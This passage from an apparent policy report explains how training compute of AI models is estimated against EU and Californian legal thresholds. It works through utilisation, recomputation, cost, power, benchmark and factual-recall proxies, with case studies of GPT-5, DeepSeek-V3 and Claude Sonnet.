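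Utilisation also has to cover the same period as L. Reflection published unusually detailed figures for Beam, which it pre-trained on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days. Utilisation was 21% during steady training and 18% averaged over all the steps the chips executed, because the system took time to regain speed after each restart. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest went on failures, recoveries, repeated work and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Applying 21% to the whole period gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 64% above the operation count. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is within 9% of the count.

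Peak speed is another source of error because it depends on the number format. Epoch AI cites a small medical model whose compute is uncertain by a factor of four because its developers didn't report the format. Published specifications may also list a higher speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero, which doesn't apply to ordinary training. Even a careful utilisation figure can mislead if it uses the peak for a different format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares a run in 4-bit arithmetic with the chip's 16-bit peak. This is a fair way to compare training speeds, but it doesn't show what share of the 4-bit peak the chip achieved.

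### Recomputation

Recomputing activations to save memory adds arithmetic. In the most extreme version, the chip repeats the whole forward pass, which raises the total from 6 × P to 8 × P operations per token. A formula from the developers of Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, uses 8 instead of 6, apparently for this reason.

The Commission excludes recomputation, so the legal total stays at 6 × P. A developer's count could therefore be 9 × 10^24 even though its chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If an investigator measured the chips' activity directly, the model would appear to exceed the threshold, and the developer would need its configuration files to show how much of the work was recomputation. Model FLOP utilisation normally leaves recomputation out, so a hardware-time estimate based on it avoids the problem.

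Recomputation can matter in one stage of a model's training and not in another. Reflection did not need it in pre-training but used full recomputation during Beam's reinforcement learning. Meta also did not need it in pre-training with sequences of 8,000 tokens.

### The Commission's Model H

Annex A.3 of the guidelines estimates the compute of eight unnamed models to justify the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest figure of the eight.

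The details match Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, which lists 370,000 H100 hours, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Those inputs give an operation count of 6.6 × 10^22, about a tenth of the Commission's figure. Model H would then have the lowest compute of the eight and fall below the threshold it helps to justify.

Low utilisation probably explains part of the gap. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median utilisation of about 20% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on H100s. *Neurograf v1* (2026) covers a family of models from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on four H100s. Utilisation reached about 50% for the mid-sized models and was much lower for the smallest and largest. But even at 20% utilisation, the estimate for Model H would be 2.6 × 10^23, four times the count. Utilisation would have to be 5% to explain the whole gap.

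The rest of the gap may be work that the count leaves out. According to the model card, Meta pruned the model, cutting parts out of a larger network, and then trained it further to recover the lost performance. If the 370,000 hours include training before the pruning, the model had more parameters for some of that time. The hours may also cover several rounds of fine-tuning, whereas the token figure covers only pre-training. Attention also adds some compute, since it accounts for a large share of the total in small models. Meta used outputs from two larger Llama models as training targets too, but the card separately lists 86,000 hours for generating them, so they probably don't explain the gap.

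The true figure is probably between the two, but only Meta's records could confirm it. The 10^23 threshold doesn't depend on this one example, since the other seven models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 and the Commission used operation counts for six of them. The 50% in the Commission's examples isn't a safe default for a developer, because a developer with its own logs would struggle to call a tenfold overestimate its best judgement.

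### Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate

Reflection ran Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, using roughly 2.2 times the chip-days of pre-training. Around 80% of the chips generated the model's attempts at tasks, and the rest updated the parameters. Reflection doesn't give a utilisation figure for this stage.

If the chips achieved the same 13% of peak speed as in pre-training, the campaign took about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total with pre-training to 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. Counting operations suggests a lower total. The model made over 100 million attempts. Even if it trained on all of them, at 8 operations per active parameter to generate and train on each token, the attempts would have had to average about 360,000 tokens to bring the total to 10^25. That seems too long, since Reflection capped output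 at 256,000 tokens when it tested the model during the campaign. Pre-training and the campaign together therefore probably leave Beam under the threshold, although the cumulative total would also include some smaller stages.

The number of tokens the model processed during reinforcement learning, including discarded attempts, would settle the dispute. Reflection has not published this number but should be able to calculate it, because its software recorded which version of the model produced each token.

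### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate within 30% "of the reported estimate". The 30% is therefore calculated from the reported figure, not the true one, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is estimating that the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer of a model that took 10^25 FLOP could acceptably report anything from 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 divided by 1.3) to 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 divided by 0.7). Two honest developers with identical models could file figures that differ by a factor of almost two, one well below the threshold and the other well above it. The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be but doesn't move the threshold. A model that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold even if its developer's estimate of 9 × 10^24 was acceptable when it was made.

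The Commission's 50% assumption narrowly fails this test for Llama 3.1 405B, because the operation count is 31% below the hardware-time estimate of 5.5 × 10^25. With the fuller count, the difference is 26%, and the assumption passes. It fails by much more for Beam's pre-training and for Model H.

Because the margin applies to total compute, a developer can be quite uncertain about a small stage of training. For example, it might know that pre-training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to within 3%, but know its reinforcement learning compute, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, only to within 50%. The total is then 10^25 FLOP, give or take about 12%. That is well within the Commission's margin, but the model could be on either side of the threshold.

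### Records that support a figure

Annex A.2 doesn't list the records that providers should keep to support an estimate. The calculations above suggest which ones matter, leaving aside whether the records are genuine:

- Configuration files and training code give the number of layers, the width, the sequence length, the active experts and any recomputation. Together these determine the operations per token.
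- Checkpoints are saved copies of the model during training. Beam's also store the position reached in the training data, so a series of them shows how many tokens the model had processed at each date.
- Performance logs record tokens per second, from which an expert can calculate utilisation.
- Scheduler logs record which job had which chips and when. Failure logs explain the time that produced no training.
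- Logs of generated text cover synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, including those the developer threw away.
- Training plans and budgets cover unfinished runs. Meta fixed a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and used smaller experiments to work out what size of model suited it, which suggested 402 billion parameters.
- Cloud bills and chip reservations show how much hardware the developer paid for.

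Some of a developer's records deserve more weight than others. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which reconstructed the compute of published brain-imaging models, preferred a running total of operations kept by the training software, then checkpoint data, then configuration files, code and descriptions in papers. It never relied on the number of parameters alone. This order of preference also makes sense for a compute dispute, because a checkpoint comes from the run itself, whereas a configuration file may describe a run that the developer later changed. Even a running total needs checking, since it depends on the formula in the software.

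Bills are the weakest evidence of how much computation a developer used. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for Beam's main job and kept the other eight as spares that could run other work, so an invoice for whole racks would overstate the number of chips on that job by an eighth. But bills can help set an upper limit on computation. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. If a developer's bills and its own hardware together account for fewer H100 hours than that, and it trained in 16-bit arithmetic, the model cannot have crossed the threshold, however heavily the chips were used.

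## Estimates from chips, power, cost and model behaviour

Outsiders seldom see a developer's logs, so they estimate training compute from public traces of its chips, buildings, electricity use and spending, and from the finished model's answers. The EU's AI Act allows this kind of evidence. Its Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a systemic-risk model by its own decision. In the text published by Mishcon de Reya as *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute, which may be measured in FLOP or "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, time and energy of training.

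These proxies have a limited role because the presumption of systemic risk depends on compute "measured in floating point operations", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can weigh a training budget directly when it designates a model, but it would have to convert the budget into FLOP to rely on the presumption. No court appears to have ruled on whether a converted figure is good enough.

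### Converting the clues to FLOP

Most of the conversions use the hardware-time formula (chips × time × speed × utilisation). An Nvidia H100 running for one hour at 40% of its 16-bit peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. This utilisation is the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. At that rate, the two main thresholds correspond to the following quantities.

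| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 7 million | 70 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Rental cost at $2 per H100-hour | $14 million | $140 million |
| Electricity | 10 GWh | 97 GWh |

The electricity row uses the power formula in Epoch AI's documentation. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Multiplying this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

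If utilisation was 20%, every figure in the table would double. Compute can't be estimated from training time without the number of chips, since 3,250 chips running for 90 days do as much computation as 32,500 running for nine days.

### Chips and clusters

Outsiders can estimate training compute most directly from the number of chips in the training cluster and how long they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that a leak analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 operations, or between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 at 30–50% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which implies 33% utilisation.

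If the leak is accurate, the remaining error is less than a factor of two. The larger risk is that the chip count or the dates are wrong. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days. The cluster size came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation, the low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ones 5.6 × 10^26. (The true range is probably a little narrower, since both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.)

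Epoch AI's list of large models gives a different figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, inferred from benchmark scores. This is below California's threshold, while the cluster figures are above it. The estimates agree only if the cluster size and run length were at the low ends of their estimated ranges and utilisation was about 21%. Utilisation that low is possible, since it was only 13% over the whole pre-training period of Reflection's Beam.

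Chip sales are weaker evidence because they are further from the training run. Epoch AI maintains a database of sales built from financial reports and company disclosures. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips as a number of H100s. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, but only 12 million if they take six.

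The company that buys the chips may also not be the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the purchases appear in the accounts of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it says roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI could only guess at the share Google DeepMind used. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

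### What the size of a fleet can rule out

The number of chips a company has sets an upper limit on the size of any one training run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, used this argument to explain why GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation, and doing so again would have meant a run of 10^27 FLOP. As Transformer reports, You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more.

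The arithmetic supports You. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about 146 days to perform 10^27 operations, and finishing in 90 days would take 325,000. OpenAI would have had to divert between 40% and 65% of its chips from its products and experiments for three to five months. That would be "pretty irresponsible", in You's words, which is a judgement about what a sensible company would do. The physical limit is higher, since all 500,000 chips working together for 90 days could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

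The same argument is almost useless at the legal thresholds for a developer as large as OpenAI, because a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 6.5% of its fleet, and one of 10^25 less than 1%. But fleet size, like bills, can show that a small developer stayed below 10^25. A thousand H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 90 days perform only 7.7 × 10^24 operations. The developer would still have to show that it rented no other chips and didn't train in 8-bit arithmetic.

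### Why a company's total reveals little about one model

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced around that time, including GPT-4.5, and found that they accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. The rest went to work such as experiments, basic research and synthetic data.

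Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when preparing to go public. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a minority of their spending too. Some of the remainder may count towards a legal threshold, because the EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data but not compute used for exploratory research. The companies' totals don't show how much went to each.

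A company's spending can buy far more compute than it uses to train a given model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If all of it had gone on H100s at $3 an hour, it would have bought about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly fifty times the American threshold. Yet by McCandlish's account, most of this year's Claude models were below that threshold.

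### Power and satellite images

Data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study the images alongside planning permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is the most useful feature in the images because it sits outside the building or on the roof. TechSpot reports that the team identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and any fans on each. From this they estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, and then how many chips that power would support.

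Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, puts a Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is 60 times the EU threshold. That is its capacity, and the user could have spent those months training one large model, training several small ones or answering users' questions. Epoch AI also marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

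Attribution is therefore the largest source of error, though the conversion from power to compute has several of its own:

- A site's total power is 20–50% higher than its computers' power because of cooling and other overheads, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.
- Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. If all its chips had been H100s, that would have powered about 1.4 million of them. Epoch AI allowed for newer models and estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents.
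- Epoch AI measures data centres' H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, as *Largest AI Data Center* explains. At that precision an H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Anyone who uses that speed for a run in 16-bit arithmetic will double the answer.

Spending gives a rough check on the OpenAI figure. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 900,000 H100s for the year, which fits a fleet that grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the period.

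An electricity bill would be better evidence than a satellite image because it records energy used, not just capacity, and Annex XIII lists energy among the possible indicators of training compute. But a meter usually covers a whole site, not a single training run. The amount of compute a bill implies also depends on the chip. An A100 is rated at 400 watts and has less than a third of an H100's speed, so 10^25 FLOP would take nearly twice as much electricity on A100s.

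Other people can only partly repeat this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. At launch it had 13 American sites, with about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. It now has 96, but a developer could still have trained a model at a site it doesn't include.

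### Spending

Sometimes the only public clue is what a model cost. The conversion is

C = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Suppose a company's chief executive says that a training run cost $20 million, and outsiders know that it used H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. They don't know the rental price, which might be from $1.50 to $3 an hour, or the utilisation, which might be from 25% to 50%.

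| | 25% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 per hour | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.50 per hour | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

A twofold range for each of the two inputs gives a fourfold range for the compute estimate, which includes the EU threshold. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each twofold range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval spans a factor of about 2.7, from 7.3 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, and still includes the threshold. On those assumptions, there is about a 70% chance that the model is over the threshold.

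Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a French model, was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its known training cost and the rates of Scaleway, a cloud provider. If the true price was 10% higher than the one used, the estimate would fall to the 10^25 threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comments from Anthropic suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so applying 2025 rates to a 2026 bill would overstate compute by about 30%.

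### What "cost" can mean

The cost of a training run depends on how it is calculated. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models from before 2024, using 142 historical prices for buying or renting chips. The prices are now out of date, but the paper's comparison of methods is still useful.

"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" prefers to estimate the cost of a training run by adding the cost of energy to the value the hardware lost during training. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. It estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million.

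The leaked figures for GPT-4 show how $800 million of hardware leads to a training cost of about $40 million. Spread over 25,000 chips, the $800 million is $32,000 each, including servers and networking. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, each was worth about $16,800 by then. Using 25,000 chips for 95 days comes to about 6,500 chip-years. For each chip-year, the formula charges 32% of a chip's value at the start of training, or about $5,400, for a total of $35 million. Electricity accounts for most of the remaining $5 million.

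The simpler method multiplied chip-hours by the price of renting from a cloud company. It gave costs about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development. Staff made up 29–49% of that cost, and total compute, including experiments and other work, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

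A reported cost therefore has to be divided by a price of the same kind. Dividing an accounting cost like the $40 million by a cloud price would underestimate the compute by about half, and dividing the $800 million purchase price by an hourly rental rate would greatly overestimate it. Cottier and colleagues also calculated their dollar figures from chip-hours, so using those figures to confirm a model's compute risks circular reasoning.

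### Price and speed

A finished model's price and speed give a rough idea of its size. A company that sells access to a model usually charges at least what it costs to run, so the price per token puts an upper limit on the arithmetic used for each token. A larger model also generates text more slowly on the same chips. To estimate training compute from size, an outsider still has to guess the number of training tokens.

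*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty in these estimates at a factor of two or more. An outsider doesn't know which chips the company uses, how many users' requests it processes together, how far it has compressed the model's numbers to save memory, or what its profit margin is.

### Benchmark scores

When Epoch AI has little other information about a model, it estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches this model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests.

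Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly have put it over the EU threshold.

Most of the error comes from differences in efficiency. A developer with better data or algorithms gets the same score from less compute, so the method overestimates its compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this by comparing only with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra computation when they answer, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because later models benefit from algorithmic progress. These exclusions cover most of the models likely to be in dispute now. For video generators, which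 have no standard tests, it relied on people's preferences between models' outputs and on the developer's resources.

### Factual recall

Li's own method avoids some of these problems by roughly estimating a model's size from the number of obscure facts it has stored. A model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle, but it has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened. Research suggests that a model can store only about two to four bits of such facts per parameter.

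Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain because the fit includes only two open models of that size.

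A five-point change in the score doubles or halves the estimated size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher when it reasoned before answering, a twelvefold difference in estimated size on Li's curve for the same model. Refusals can also lower the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often, not to its being smaller. A developer that trained its model to admit ignorance more readily would therefore make it seem smaller to outsiders.

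There is also a mismatch with the operation count, because recall tracks a model's total parameters and not the active ones.

Li's other test may be more useful to a regulator. It compares the wrong answers that two models give about rare facts, because models that share weights tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap between consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was low enough for Li to class each as a retrained model, not an update of the one before. The distinction matters in the EU, where an updated model carries over all the compute of its earlier versions. Only the developer's checkpoints could confirm the result.

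### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI's public database covers more than 3,700 models and is the main source of outside figures for training compute. Each entry has a confidence label, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The last two columns of the table show how far an estimate must be from the EU threshold for the whole interval to fall on one side.

| Label | 90% interval | Wholly above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Wholly below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
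|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

An estimate is rated Confident if the developer reported the figure or if the only unknown is something like utilisation, which normally falls within a narrow range. Estimates with more ambiguity are rated Likely, and those that depend mostly on plausible guesses about hardware and training time are rated Speculative.

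These categories are broad and don't measure the uncertainty of individual estimates. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is known to much better than a factor of 3 because Meta published its parameter and training token counts. The label also reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and data), so a model's compute estimate may be more certain than its label indicates.

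Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Its labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) differ slightly from the database's three. If the two sets correspond, only Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 have intervals wholly above the threshold, and Grok-2's is right at the edge. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but could be above it. The list labels GPT-4 low-precision, but Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate. The interval around the same 2.1 × 10^25 figure is a factor of 10 with the first label and a factor of 31 with the second.

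Epoch AI's database also counts compute differently from the EU. Its main figure includes pre-training and any earlier models used as components, but it records fine-tuning separately. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning or private synthetic data, the total under EU rules could be well above Epoch AI's figure.

### GPT-5

GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, shows how much these clues can reveal when a developer discloses little. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* identifies the training hardware as Microsoft's Azure AI supercomputers, but no official compute figure appears to have followed.

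The best-known outside analysis is Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It argues that reasoning techniques adopted from late 2024 let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, so OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 by applying much more post-training to a smaller model. Applying that much post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5 in its final training run.

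That ranks the models by compute without giving a FLOP figure. If GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as its cluster suggests, GPT-5 could have used much less and still exceeded the American threshold.

GPT-5's price gives a rough idea of its size. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens at launch, half the price of GPT-4o. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $1.25 pays for 8.9 × 10^17 operations, or 890 billion for each of the million tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model would have about 445 billion active parameters if OpenAI sold at cost, and 220 billion if half the price was margin. Both estimates would double if OpenAI ran the model in 8-bit arithmetic.

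If GPT-5 has 220 billion active parameters, its pre-training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 7.6 trillion tokens, half as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would pass 10^26 after about 76 trillion, five times as many as Meta used. On this evidence, GPT-5 is probably over the EU threshold, but whether it is over the American one depends on its token count, which only OpenAI knows.

Li's later study is consistent with Epoch AI's account. It estimates that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion total parameters, with a 90% interval from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion. That is about the same as the earlier GPT-4.1 and o3, which suggests that OpenAI had not moved to a much larger model. The increase seems to have come with GPT-5.5, at 4.7 trillion. Li's main table omits GPT-4.5, so the study can't be used to test the ranking directly.

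The parameter estimate also leaves the training compute uncertain. With 2 trillion parameters and as many training tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP if every parameter was active, and 8.7 × 10^24 if the active share was as small as Beam's. Before adding any reinforcement learning or synthetic data, the higher figure exceeds both thresholds and the lower one exceeds neither. Knowing the active parameter count, an internal figure, would remove most of that range.

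## How published and outside figures have held up

OpenAI may never publish the numbers that would settle the estimates of GPT-5's training compute. For a few other models, the developer has since disclosed something about the compute used, so outside estimates can be checked. Those estimates were nearly always too high, usually by two to ten times. But developers choose which figures to release, and a company whose model used more compute than people think has little reason to correct them.

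### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented case is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. It calculated the cost by multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so the cost isn't separate evidence of the compute used.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, so 2.788 million H800 hours at full speed would give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The pre-training count is 33% of that maximum, which is close to the 35% for Llama 3.1 405B and within the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

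An outsider with only the chip-hours could still have badly overestimated V3's training compute. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and the H800's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Using the 8-bit peak and the European Commission's 50% utilisation, the chip-hours convert to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the operation count and just below the EU threshold.

The agreement between DeepSeek's reported hours and token count for V3 doesn't rule out a large understatement of the hours. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but the hours and the token count both come from DeepSeek. If the company had used three times as many hours as it reported, utilisation would have been 11%, not far below the 13% for Reflection's Beam. For pre-training to have crossed 10^25 FLOP, though, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times what it reported.

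The rival figures in the dispute, about 50,000 chips and about $1 billion, describe all the Nvidia Hopper-generation chips that DeepSeek had reportedly bought. Both appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, which covers a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei used them to compare DeepSeek's stock of chips with those of the big American companies, which he said were two to three times as large.

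Both sets of figures can be true. The V3 run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days, and a fleet of 50,000 such chips could have done the same work in just over two days. It is a mistake to estimate the run's compute from the size or cost of the whole fleet. For example, treating the $1 billion as a rental bill at $2 per chip-hour and assuming 40% utilisation gives 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times the operation count and well over the American threshold.

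Amodei, a competitor who was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, said that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older "for a good deal less cost", though nowhere near the ratios people had suggested. He didn't call the cheap run a fabrication. He also said that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching a model that cost $20 million to $50 million would take $6 million to $22 million 7 to 10 months later. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is slightly below that range, which is a good result but a plausible one.

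DeepSeek's next model, R1, allows a check on an outside estimate of reinforcement learning compute. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took roughly 20% of R1's compute budget. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that this stage took about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. That is about 5% of the combined hours for V3 and R1, so the outside estimate was about four times too high if DeepSeek's count is complete.

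### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, described Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic then contacted him, and he wrote in a correction that the company had told him the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2 March 2025).

The two parts of Anthropic's message are consistent. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $50 million buys between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while 10^26 would cost $140 million. If Anthropic meant an accounting cost, which tends to be about half the cloud price, the upper figure rises to about 7 × 10^25, still below 10^26. Mollick's figure was therefore probably three to seven times too high. Had SB 53 been in force, this difference would have determined whether the model counted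 as a frontier model in California.

On most assumptions, the same message implies that the model was above the EU threshold. That conclusion depends on a secondhand remark about cost, which didn't give a price per chip-hour or state what the cost included. Epoch AI started from the same remark when it estimated a range for the model, so that range can't confirm what Anthropic said.

Amodei had already made a similar correction for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder quotes him as saying it cost "a few $10M's" to train, contrary to reports of billions. Both Sonnet figures may largely describe the same work. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pre-training loss, 0.279, in data that Anthropic released in December 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The identical losses suggest, but do not prove, that Anthropic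 pre-trained once and improved the result twice.

That would also mislead anyone estimating compute from test scores. The three models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Someone who inferred compute from these scores would have concluded that 3.7 Sonnet's training run was much bigger than 3.5 Sonnet's.

It is still unclear what should count toward 3.5 Sonnet's training compute. SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to generate synthetic data for 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reproduces the passage. Amodei denied that a larger unreleased model had produced such data. He also said that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the version released in June 2024. SemiAnalysis may have meant the improved version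 released that October. If the data existed and stayed private, the Commission's rules would count the compute used to generate it, and "a few tens of millions" might not include that compute.

### The December 2026 statements

Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 was much broader. McCandlish wrote on X that most of that year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan (2026) gave the same figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, according to IT之家 (2026). Their statements count as one piece of evidence because both are officers of the same company and spoke on the same day.

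"Most" doesn't identify any particular model, and it allows for exceptions. Anthropic's releases range from small models, such as Haiku 5.5, to Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and the small ones count toward the majority. But McCandlish added that the group includes "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so at least two important models were under the threshold. The wording also suggests that some models were over it. A single model over the threshold would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53.

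Neither statement came with a counting method that would let an outsider compare the figure with a legal threshold. Three choices could move it:

- Reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes it. 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's article is less clear, because it lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data as uses of compute in contrast to the total for a single training run.
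- Reused weights. If Anthropic continued training an older model and counted only the new work, the Commission's total would be higher.
- Number format. A developer could convert 8-bit operations to a 16-bit equivalent, which would halve the figure or more. The Commission counts every operation equally.

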